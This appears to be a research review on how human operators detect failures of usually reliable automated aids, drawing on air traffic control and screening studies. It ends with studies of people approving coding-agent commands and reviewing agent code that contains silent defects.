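In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave each imperfect aid only one kind of error. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge. They had to do some mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge was out of range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half the trials contained a failure. One aid signalled every failure but also raised a false alarm in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both were right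 in 60% of trials, and the researchers again told students which kind of error to expect.

Students whose aid gave false alarms tracked the target much worse than those with a perfect aid. Their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with about 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. It was 182 for students whose aid missed failures, though the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. If false alarms affected only compliance, students whose aid gave them would have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded and tracked the target as well as those with a perfect aid.

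Students with the false-alarm aid also took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with a perfect aid and 0.37 with the aid that missed failures. They were worse than the other groups at telling failures from normal operation. False alarms therefore seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

Students accepted about a third of the false alarms but caught 95% of the misses, a far higher share than operators usually catch when misses are rare. Misses were very common here, and students knew to look for them.

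Dixon and colleagues offered three possible reasons why false alarms affected reliance. The frequent alarms may have disrupted the students' attention. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may do more damage to trust in the aid as a whole. Or students may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alarm. The researchers doubted the third explanation because the students responded slowly when the alarm came.

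It still seems plausible that the students were looking ahead, because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. The safe range changed every time, so even a student who fully trusted the aid's silence had a good reason to read the gauge early. The students may then have checked it again after the alarm, which would explain the slow responses. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms harm other work, but weaker evidence that they make people distrust an aid's silence.

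This aid also differs from one in actual use because so many of the trials contained real failures. To make 44% of its warnings false, the experimenters had to have it raise an alarm in 80% of normal trials. When real failures are rare, an aid can be silent nearly all the time and 44% of its warnings can still be false.

### When a lower threshold helps

Wickens and Colcombe got a more favourable result for false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft for any that would come too close. Each condition had 80 aircraft, and the aid was 75% reliable throughout. In the first experiment, a simple version of the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alarms. In the second, which used a lower threshold and 12 new pilots, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

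The pilots' sensitivity in detecting conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38 with the lower threshold, and their tracking error fell by 11%. They responded about a second later in some conditions, which may have helped accuracy by giving each conflict longer to develop. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. Some of it may have come from differences between the groups, since different people took part in the two experiments.

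About 72% of the simple version's warnings were real at the lower threshold, compared with 56% for the aid in the gauge experiment. In Rovira and Parasuraman's study, controllers also gained more from an aid prone to false alarms than from one prone to misses. A modest excess of false alarms may therefore be better than more misses. Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending their result to systems in which fewer than half of the warnings are real, and many air traffic aids are in that range.

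### Conflict alerts in working control rooms

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts in US en-route facilities and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports. For en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low, the estimate was 91%. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded. A nuisance alert may concern a real conflict that the controller has already dealt with, so it isn't always a false alarm.

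Controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, and many of those alerts were very brief. Many may have needed no response, so this alone doesn't show that controllers had stopped taking alerts seriously. A cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond late or not at all to a true warning because they have heard so many false ones. To find one, researchers have to look at the true alerts separately.

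In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed course, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Of the alerts, 47% were false. They found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, as facilities with a larger share of false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation.

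The results probably differed from those in the laboratory because controllers depended less on the warnings. They often acted before the alert appeared, so they had evidently found those conflicts by watching the traffic, and false alarms couldn't have slowed those responses. The positive predictive value can't explain the difference, because it was about the same in these facilities (53%) as for the gauge aid (56%).

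The study does not rule out some effect. Comparing five facilities gives little power to detect a relation, even with about 260 true alerts. Every facility had some false alerts, so the comparison would not show a slowing that was equal across facilities. The result is also little evidence about controllers who depend heavily on an aid to find conflicts.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li of Cranfield University studied an air traffic control system with far more false alerts. The system, used in West African upper airspace, produced 315 short-term conflict alerts from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed them all and classed 313 as false. The paper gives the false share as 99.9% in its summary and 99.99% in its results, but the counts give 99.4%.

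Most of these false alarms came from errors in combining position data, not from a low threshold. In 229 cases, the system failed to match a single aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft was broadcasting, and treated the two as separate aircraft in the same place. In another 29 cases, it compared two such false positions with each other. Removing these alerts requires combining the position data correctly. Raising the threshold would not remove them, because any useful conflict aid has to warn about two aircraft in the same place.

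The other 55 false alerts involved two aircraft that were far enough apart. Diack and colleagues linked these to controllers closing an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Ten said false alerts reduced their situation awareness, 19 said false alerts increased their workload, and three reported no effect. Nineteen said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. The survey used yes-or-no questions, so it recorded what controllers believed and did not measure how well they understood the traffic.

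The system issued only about one alert a day across the whole airspace. Its failures were fairly infrequent, but they looked frequent because correct warnings were much rarer. There were only two true alerts in 11 months, too few to show whether controllers respond to them late. The records contained no incidents involving a false or missed alert, possibly because controllers had other, more reliable warnings of conflicts. A controller who inhibits every such alert will nearly always be right, but will lose the system's last warning when a real conflict occurs.

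### Graded warnings

Designers can use a likelihood alert, which shows how likely a conflict is instead of only giving a warning or no signal. One version shows red for a probable conflict and amber for a possible one, so the operator can respond to red at once and finish another task before checking amber.

Earlier experiments gave the idea some support. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that when a tracking task was difficult, likelihood alerts helped people with the task the alerts were about, but not with the tracking. St. John and Manes (2002) found that graded information improved accuracy in a visual search, but their participants had no other task.

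Wickens and Colcombe also compared a graded alert with a simple one and found no general benefit. In the first experiment, pilots with the graded alert tracked slightly worse, and they responded to conflicts faster when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard. In the second, the graded alert made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was hard.

The grades may simply have carried too little information.

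| Threshold | Simple alert: real | Graded alert, top level: real | Graded alert, middle level: real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (first experiment) | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Lower (second experiment) | 72% | 71% | 50% |

The top-level alert gave pilots little more reason to be confident than the simple alert did, and in the second experiment it gave them no more. The middle-level alert was about as likely to be wrong as right. A graded alert might help more if its top level were nearly always right, but these experiments did not test that.

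In *Separation management human-in-the-loop simulation*, a 2016 study for the FAA, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues studied how the reliability and location of Conflict Probe alerts affected controllers. They concluded that showing only red alerts on the radar controller's display would probably improve performance. Adding yellow alerts might give controllers too much information, although they wanted to know about some near-conflicts.

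### Telling people which way the aid errs

People who know which kind of error to expect could in principle adjust by checking the warnings of an aid prone to false alarms and the silences of an aid prone to misses. In the drone and gauge experiments, everyone knew which kind of error the imperfect aids made, yet false alarms still seemed to affect what people did when the aid was silent. The experiments had no uninformed group, so we can't tell whether the information helped.

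In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people search sonar images for mines. Half the images contained a mine. An aid marked suspected mines and was right in 83% of the images at both of its settings. At one setting it made 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 images, and at the other 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Before each block of trials, the experimenters told one group the aid's setting and a false-alarm rate, and told the other group only that the aid was imperfect.

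The informed group trusted the aid more and was about equally willing to report a mine at both settings, whereas the uninformed group became more willing when the aid raised more false alarms. Since mines were equally common throughout, the uninformed group may have been copying the aid's tendency to report them. But the information did not make people significantly better at telling mines from other objects. Both groups averaged 81% or 82% correct with the aid, slightly below their 84% without it after practice.

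The wording of the information may have limited its value. The script gave the false-alarm rate as 12% or 24% of the trials, but those were percentages of the images without a mine. The true rates over all the images were 6% and 12%. The informed group trusted the aid more even though the stated rate, taken literally, was twice the true one.

Knocton and colleagues suggested that future experiments tell people the positive predictive value instead. In their task it was 87% at one setting and 79% at the other, so knowing it might not have changed people's behaviour much. Knowing it would matter more with a conflict aid like the one in the first example. A controller who hears that the aid raises a false alarm for only 1% of safe pairs may expect most of its warnings to be real, when only about one in eleven is.

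## Designs that change how often operators meet or expect a failure

An operator who knows which kind of error an aid usually makes still has to decide when to check it. Designers can influence that decision by warning operators when a failure is more likely, letting them experience failures in training, or planting artificial failures during work. They can also make checks quicker, or give operators enough to do that they keep following the task. Researchers have tried several of these designs, but they often used common or obvious failures, or measured only engagement and workload.

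### Telling operators when to expect a failure

Operators usually form their expectations by using the aid, so most experimenters change those expectations by changing how often the aid fails. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) changed them through instructions instead. Participants controlled simulated air traffic, either unaided or with an aid that detected and resolved conflicts. Some participants expected the aid's reliability to stay constant, and others expected it to vary. The aid missed one conflict, either when participants expected high reliability or when they expected low reliability.

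When participants expected low reliability, they detected the miss better and trusted the aid less. They had not yet seen the aid fail, so the difference must have come from the instructions. Trust still rose with time on the task before the failure, which suggests that a run of correct results affected people even when warned.

The experiment is close to a direct test of whether trust affects detection, because it changed trust without changing the aid's performance. But telling people that the aid is currently less reliable also suggests that they check it, which they can do whatever their level of trust. The better detection may therefore have come more from following that suggestion than from a change in trust.

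The aid reduced workload, but participants did no better at the tasks it didn't cover, and they felt less engaged. They apparently had time to spare, so extra checking may have interfered little with their other tasks. A controller in a busy sector would have to take time away from other work to do it.

Such warnings are only possible if somebody knows when the aid is more likely to fail. In the earlier example, a 10-second check was worthwhile only if the aid failed more than once in 60 times. An aid that misses 2 of 300 conflicts fails too rarely to justify checking them all. But if one of the two misses is among 30 conflicts that involve an unusual climb, the failure rate for those conflicts is 1 in 30, so checking them is worthwhile. The operator can then catch half of the failures by checking a tenth of the conflicts.

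This may be why the instructions helped here, while telling people about an aid's errors did little for accuracy in the mine-hunting experiment. Knocton and colleagues told participants about an overall tendency that applied equally to every image, so they didn't know which images to examine more carefully.

A warning about the weak periods can also reassure operators about the other periods. In the example, one failure remains among the other 270 conflicts, which the operator now has less reason to check. The warning will usually seem unnecessary, because the aid handles 29 of the 30 unusual climbs correctly. After a few sessions, operators may respond to it as they do to other alerts that are mostly false.

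### Failures in training

Designers could also let operators experience failures before they start work. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with a simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed the cause and recommended what to do. Operators could look up the system's readings to check the diagnosis before acting on it.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on this system. Some of them encountered wrong diagnoses in training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The researchers compared the number of readings each person looked up with the number needed to verify the diagnosis. People generally checked too little, but those who had encountered failures in training checked significantly more. This training reduced the risk of following a false diagnosis later but did not eliminate it, and the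 people who followed one had tended to check less.

Counting readings this way provides the standard of comparison that the gauge studies lacked. The standard is demanding, since an operator with other work to do may reasonably not verify everything.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a similar experiment with misses, also with 24 people. Those who had experienced misses in training checked more for faults that the aid had not reported, and made fewer errors of omission. They did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully and were just as likely to act on wrong ones, so they had apparently learned only that the aid could miss faults.

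In 2016, Sauer and colleagues compared automated aids' missed faults with their wrong diagnoses. They trained 45 people for 3.5 hours on a simulated process with an aid that was fully reliable, tended to miss faults or tended to misdiagnose them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than misses did.

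| Failures experienced in training | Effect on checking | Effect on later errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey) | More checking of diagnoses | Risk of following false advice remained |
| Misses (Bahner and colleagues) | More checking for unreported faults, but not of diagnoses | Fewer omissions, no fewer commissions |
| Misses (Sauer and colleagues) | Not the main measure | Very strong tendency to accept a wrong diagnosis |

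The last result may have occurred because people who train with an aid that only misses faults learn to search for faults when it reports none and to trust its diagnosis when it reports one. Similarly, if an air traffic aid issues resolution advisories and a trainer plants only missed conflicts, controllers could become more willing to accept a bad heading.

Even when training includes wrong advice, more checking does not always prevent a commission error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, identified three ways in which people come to follow a false diagnosis. They may fail to look up all the relevant readings, discount a reading that contradicts the diagnosis, or look at that reading without taking it in. Training that only makes people open more readings addresses only the first problem.

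Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing automation failures during training increased checking and reduced omissions, and instructions helped Bowden and colleagues' participants find a missed conflict. The evidence that either method stops people accepting wrong advice is much weaker, but a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected in an experiment with 24 people.

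The effects of training may also wear off. In Sauer and colleagues' experiment, the groups' trust in the aid differed after training, but the differences disappeared during the test session. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than good experience did, which should help the effects of training last. However, operators at work have far more good experience than bad.

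The simple learning model from the discussion of trust gives a rough estimate of how long the effect of seeing failures in training might last. If an operator sees 20 recommendations in training and two are wrong, the operator then expects a failure rate of 3 in 22, or about 14%. If the aid makes no errors at work, the expected rate falls to 1 in 60 after 158 correct recommendations, and checking stops being worthwhile. At 30 recommendations a session, that takes a little over five sessions. An operator who gave failures extra weight would keep checking longer. Either way, an annual refresher would be too infrequent if it were the only thing keeping operators alert.

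### Artificial failures during work

Airport screeners are continually reminded that a bag may contain a threat by threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If screeners report the threat, they see a message that it was artificial and can examine the bag again without it. If they pass the bag, they see a message that they missed an artificial threat. Screeners get regular practice and immediate feedback, and their employers get a record of how many artificial threats they find.

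The same approach could make an aid's failures seem more common. Suppose an aid gives 200 recommendations and one is wrong, a failure rate of 0.5%. If the designers add nine wrong recommendations, the rate rises to 10 in 209, or 4.8%. By the criterion formula given earlier, an ideal operator who has a sensitivity of 2 and treats both kinds of error as equally bad would detect about 5% of the failures at the lower rate and 31% at the higher one. Because the operator's criterion would be more lenient at the higher rate, the operator would also wrongly report about one more of the 199 correct recommendations.

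#### Whether it improves detection

The laboratory experiments are encouraging but don't test quite the same thing. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people in simulated baggage searches from missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded when they interrupted the search with short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. People then kept a better criterion for reporting a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The newly trained airport screeners in Wolfe's later experiment also improved after a burst of frequent threats.

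Both experiments used concentrated bursts, whereas threat image projection spreads its artificial threats through a shift, which may have a different effect. A burst gives a screener strong, recent evidence that threats occur, but a screener who sees an artificial threat every so often may settle into a routine. The experiments on the regularity of failures suggest that some variation would help.

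A high score on artificial threats doesn't show that screeners find more real ones. Real bombs are too rare at checkpoints for an airport to compare how many its screeners catch with and without the software. Inspectors could instead send testers through with dummy weapons, which the screener would see like any other object in a real bag. To measure the benefit, inspectors would have to run the same covert tests at checkpoints with different rates of artificial threats.

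The benefit may also be limited to threats that resemble the artificial ones. Godwin and colleagues (2010) had people search X-ray images for two kinds of threat and found that they did worse with whichever kind appeared less often. If most of the artificial threats are guns and knives, screeners may still miss an unusual bomb. Designers of a conflict aid can likewise plant only the failures they have thought of, and unforeseen ones may be the most dangerous.

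#### What it costs

Checking the nine artificial failures in the example takes only 90 seconds, at 10 seconds each. But the operator now also checks the 200 real recommendations, which takes 33 minutes and catches one real failure. If missing that failure is as bad as losing 600 seconds, the operator uses 33 minutes to save 10. Planting failures leads the operator to check as though real failures were nearly ten times as common, even though checking a real recommendation is no more valuable than before. This extra checking makes sense only if a missed failure does much more harm than 600 seconds of lost work, as it often could in air traffic control.

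Artificial failures may also cause operators to lose trust in good advice. If nine are added to every 200 real recommendations, an aid that is right 99.5% of the time appears to be right only 95.2% of the time. If operators then reject two more good recommendations in every 200, those rejections outnumber the one real failure they might catch. This may still be worthwhile if rejecting good advice takes a few seconds and accepting bad advice causes a loss of separation.

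Telling operators which failures were artificial should limit the loss of trust, but it also shows them how rare real failures are. They would then keep checking mainly because they can't tell the two apart when a failure happens, and perhaps because a supervisor will see how many they missed. This could be enough to keep them alert, though some may resent the aid as a way of monitoring them.

The method depends on operators not recognising the artificial failures. An inserted image might have an unnatural edge, or come from a small library that a screener has memorised. Suppose the operator recognises six of the nine artificial failures. Only the other three affect what the operator expects from an ordinary recommendation, so the apparent failure rate is 4 in 203, or 2%, instead of 4.8%. The operator's score would still include the six recognised failures, so managers might overestimate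 how well the operator detects failures.

The opposite danger is that somebody acts on an artificial failure before learning that it isn't real. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2004 that officials had shut down threat image projection after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they feared that screeners would mistake an artificial image for a real threat and cause delays and panic. The Transportation Security Administration began to bring the system back in October 2003, with a larger library of images.

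A checkpoint can hold a bag for a few seconds while the screener reads the message, but a controller can't stop the traffic. There are three obvious ways to plant a failure in a conflict aid, and each has its own hazard:

- The designers could suppress the alert for a real conflict, which would remove a protection from real aircraft.
- They could add imaginary aircraft to the display, but a controller might turn a real aircraft to avoid one.
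- They could insert wrong advice about real aircraft. If the controller accepted it, the software would have to stop the instruction before it reached the pilot.

Planting wrong advice is probably safest where controllers send instructions by data link, because software can block a message more easily than an instruction spoken over the radio. Even with data link, planted failures would take up controllers' time, so the software would need to withhold them when traffic was heavy. Controllers might then learn that no failures are planted at those times, which is when missing a real one would matter most.

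### Quicker checks

Designers can instead make checking faster without changing the failure rate. For example, a tool might draw a line between two aircraft and show the controller the distance between them, or project both tracks to their closest approach. If the tool cuts a check from 10 seconds to 3, checking becomes worthwhile at a failure rate of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 60. Operators would then have good reason to check the aid in the previous example without any artificial failures. Checking all 200 recommendations would take 10 minutes instead of 33.

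The case for such tools is based more on this arithmetic than on trials with a rare failure, and the arithmetic assumes that operators will use them. If use is voluntary, the operators who most need to check the aid may be the least likely to open the tool. The tool must also use a different data source from the aid. In the Delft experiment, a measuring line that used the same late position reports as the aid would have made the bad headings look correct.

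#### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Making the aid more transparent, by showing the operator the reasons for its advice, is another way to shorten a check. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people who chose between two crewless vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the importance of each varied by mission. A hazard on a vehicle's path, such as a thunderstorm, changed its figures.

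An aid recommended one of two vehicles as Plan A and gave the other as Plan B. It sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect. Participants had 60 seconds to choose a plan and say whether the aid's information was accurate, then learned whether they had been right. The aid was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. The instructions described the 65% aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% aid as highly reliable but not perfect, without giving the percentages.

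All participants saw the aid's final scores for both vehicles. Half also saw which hazards the aid had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each. That half could find an error by comparing the adjustments with the map, whereas the others had to work backwards from the final scores.

| | Less transparent, 90% reliable | More transparent, 65% reliable | More transparent, 90% reliable |
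|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 67% | 76% | 65% |

The extra information cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 seconds to 13.5 and slightly lowered workload. It also helped people use good advice. With the less transparent display, people handled good advice correctly less often when the aid was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable, but this difference disappeared with the more transparent display.

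But the extra information didn't help people reject bad advice from the more reliable aid. They still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations, although the display now showed the evidence against them. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined this evidence less closely when the aid was usually right. Without eye tracking, the researchers couldn't tell whether people had ignored the evidence or had looked at it and failed to understand it. People seem to have used the transparency to decide faster rather than to check the advice more carefully.

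The evidence for a difference between 65% and 76% is mixed. A planned comparison found it significant, but the broader analysis found no significant effect of reliability on rejections and no significant interaction between reliability and transparency. The results for the 90% aid also rest on at most 12 wrong recommendations per person.

To score on the measure of using good advice, a participant had to accept the right plan and also judge correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Someone who accepted a good plan but missed a harmless error in the aid's figures counted as failing. Some of the benefit may therefore be a better understanding of the aid rather than a greater willingness to follow it.

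This study did not test rare failures, because its aid erred once in ten missions and feedback every time repeatedly reminded people that it could be wrong. If transparency didn't help people reject bad advice under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to help when an aid errs once in a thousand recommendations.

### Periods of manual control

People may notice more failures if they regularly do the aid's job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in the gauge task over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges from the aid for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Other participants had the aid throughout.

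All the groups detected few of the aid's failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that took manual control for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward than before. This is evidence about detection, not just engagement. But because the aid failed repeatedly, it doesn't show whether the benefit would last until a failure weeks later.

The benefit could have come from encountering frequent faults rather than from being active. During the manual period, people had to find every fault themselves, so they encountered faults often, much as people did in the unreliable blocks of the experiments with alternating reliability. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having one group monitor the gauges by hand for ten minutes with hardly any faults.

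More faults go unresolved during manual control. In the earlier gauge experiments, people working by hand caught about 70% of faults, or 11 of the 16 in a ten-minute block, while a person and the steady, reliable aid together dealt with nearly 15. Each manual block would therefore leave about 3.5 more faults unresolved. If it then raised the detection of the aid's failures from one-third to two-thirds, and there were two failures per block, operators would catch about 0.7 more faults in each later block. Making up the loss would take more than five blocks, or nearly an hour. Manual control would be more worthwhile if the aid broke down completely, since everything would then depend on the operator.

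An air traffic centre could avoid most of this loss by running the aid in the background and having it warn the controller of any conflict left unresolved. But controllers who knew about the backup would have less reason to search carefully, so the exercise might be less useful.

### Questions about the traffic

An aid can also keep an operator involved by asking questions. Kim's 2019 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, tested a tool that asked participants about the current traffic while a fully automated system controlled it. Participants had to look at the aircraft to answer. The automation eventually stopped working, and they had to resolve conflicts by hand.

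Workload usually jumps at such a moment because the operator has to understand the traffic while controlling it. The questions significantly reduced this peak but did not clearly improve safety or how efficiently participants controlled the aircraft. With only eight participants, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement.

This was a test of recovery after a breakdown. An operator who is ready to take over when the automation stops can still fail to notice that, while still running, it has missed a pair of aircraft on a collision course. Questions might help with that too if they happened to direct the operator to the right part of the display.

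Answering a question for 10 seconds every three minutes would take more than 5% of the operator's time. The interruption may be welcome in a quiet sector, but in heavy traffic it could delay a check that the controller was about to make, so the tool would need some way to judge how busy the controller was.

### Adapting to the operator's vigilance

Fixed schedules of questions or manual work are the same for every operator, whereas adaptive automation changes how much the aid does according to the situation or the operator's condition. The simplest trigger for a change is an event, such as a rise in traffic. Another is a decline in the operator's performance, but when failures are rare, the first sign of decline may be a missed failure, which is too late. Researchers have therefore looked for physiological signs of lost vigilance.

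Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, describe a system they built that estimated an air traffic controller's vigilance from eye movements and from brain activity recorded at the scalp. Faster beta rhythms tend to be stronger when a person is alert, and slower alpha and theta rhythms tend to strengthen as vigilance falls. The automated aid did as much as it could while vigilance was adequate, and returned some tasks to the controller, such as accepting arriving aircraft, when vigilance declined.

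Fourteen professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service each worked through two realistic scenarios set in the airspace around an airport. Automation stayed at its highest level in one scenario, and the system adjusted the level in the other. Vigilance declined during long periods of high automation, and the adaptive system counteracted this by keeping controllers more involved. Performance measures and the controllers' own ratings also supported this conclusion.

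The scenarios contained very few conflicts, which is realistic but makes detection hard to measure. The experiment is therefore better evidence about vigilance and involvement than about whether controllers would catch a rare failure. The brain measure also both controlled the aid and helped to show that the aid had worked. More manual activity could change the brain rhythms without making a controller more likely to notice an unmarked conflict. Researchers could test the aid without relying on the brain measure by planting the same miss in both conditions and comparing how many controllers found it.

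The speed of the measurement limits what such a system can do. Di Flumeri and colleagues describe earlier systems that calculated an engagement index over a moving 40-second window. A gradual decline over several minutes would show up clearly, but a 3-second lapse would fill only 7.5% of the window. Adaptation is therefore better suited to a slow loss of vigilance than to a brief lapse. Controllers would also have to wear sensors at work and accept their employer's equipment recording their brain activity.

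Griffiths and colleagues suggest operators' own ratings of workload and fatigue as another possible trigger, because rises in both predicted worse handling of the aid's failures in their 2025 experiment. Ratings need no sensors, but the simulation had to be paused to collect them, and real traffic can't be paused.

The workload result also complicates the usual remedy of handing tasks back to the controller. Doing so may restore a bored controller's attention, but it would give more work to a controller who is less vigilant because of exhaustion and may need a break. A brain measure that shows only low vigilance may not distinguish between the two.

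## AI assistants that are usually right

The aids in the earlier experiments had narrow jobs, such as watching gauges or projecting the tracks of aircraft. A language model, which writes text in reply to a request, can attempt almost any task a person can describe. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on a computer. Its user is still a supervisor, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) explains that the user has to check both the code the agent produces and the actions it takes while producing it. Users who review the code carefully may not be as careful when approving actions, and researchers know little about how the two are related.

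Few experiments with language models or coding agents have both varied how often the assistant errs and measured whether people noticed the errors. The closest evidence comes from studies that planted one failure, varied when failures occurred in a session, or varied the error rate but measured something other than detection.

### One dangerous command in a session

Many coding agents ask permission before running a command. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested how well people screen these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

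Because so many people took part, the 95% interval is only about 12% to 16%, far narrower than in the single-failure experiments with aircraft. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. As in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, the lower refusal rate late in a session could come from a longer run of harmless events or from more time on the task. Anthropic doesn't say how the research firm chose when the command appeared, so people who reached 50 requests before it may also have been quicker to click.

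The study had no condition in which testers judged the same commands as their only task. Some testers may have read the command without understanding the danger. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, which gave them less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

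People do better when they are looking for danger. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players who knew that some commands were threats caught about two-thirds of the threats over 40,000 plays, compared with less than a seventh in Anthropic's study. Experiments on rare targets would predict a difference in this direction, but the commands and the people also differed, and players couldn't judge some of the commands without knowing more about the computer.

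### Faulty code that passes its tests

Reviewing finished code is a different task because the user has to find the fault as well as judge it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed automatic checks in another, and in the third had a silent defect, meaning a fault that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

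Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The agent's code was wrong in two tasks out of three, so these misses can't be due to errors being rare. A passed check seems to have reassured people even when they had good reason to doubt the agent.

The order of the tasks gives some evidence about timing.

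| Position of the silent defect within its round | Defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 39% of 36 |
| Immediately after the visible failure | 50% of 24 |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 9% of 11 |

Dissanayake and colleagues found a significant difference between the last two rows (*p* = 0.046). This may mean that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but only until the agent next gets something right. But if the effect had only worn off, detection should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%. The last row is based on 11 tasks by six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing the defect. The last two rows also correspond to 13 defects fixed after a visible failure, while the paper's overall rate of 40% corresponds to 14. If the missing one belongs in the last row, 9%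 becomes 18%.

The change between rounds was clearer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for part of this, but learning what they had missed probably helped too. People in the gauge experiments were never told what they had missed.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no significant difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Similarly, Griffiths and colleagues' participants who were better at judging aircraft pairs coped better when a conflict aid failed.

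### Different error rates and early errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the error rate. Each of 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively.

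People therefore relied less on a tool that failed more often, but the change was small. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the observed rate, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25 depending on that rate, a drop of 20 cents from the most reliable tool to the least. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability may have lowered all the bids and narrowed the differences. The experiment doesn't show how well people notice failures, because participants found out about every failure they watched.

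In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured error detection and varied the errors at the start of the session. They asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly produced by an AI, each against a table from a company report. The first three figures were all correct for half of the people and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

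The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven, which is evidence against a lasting first impression, at least when errors are common. But an operator might see hundreds of correct results before a rare failure, far more than the three here, and errors soon became frequent for everybody.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the right one. The second group corrected fewer of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). This looks more like a stricter response criterion than a reduced ability to tell right from wrong. If only one figure in 100 had been wrong, the same change would have improved overall accuracy while letting more errors through.

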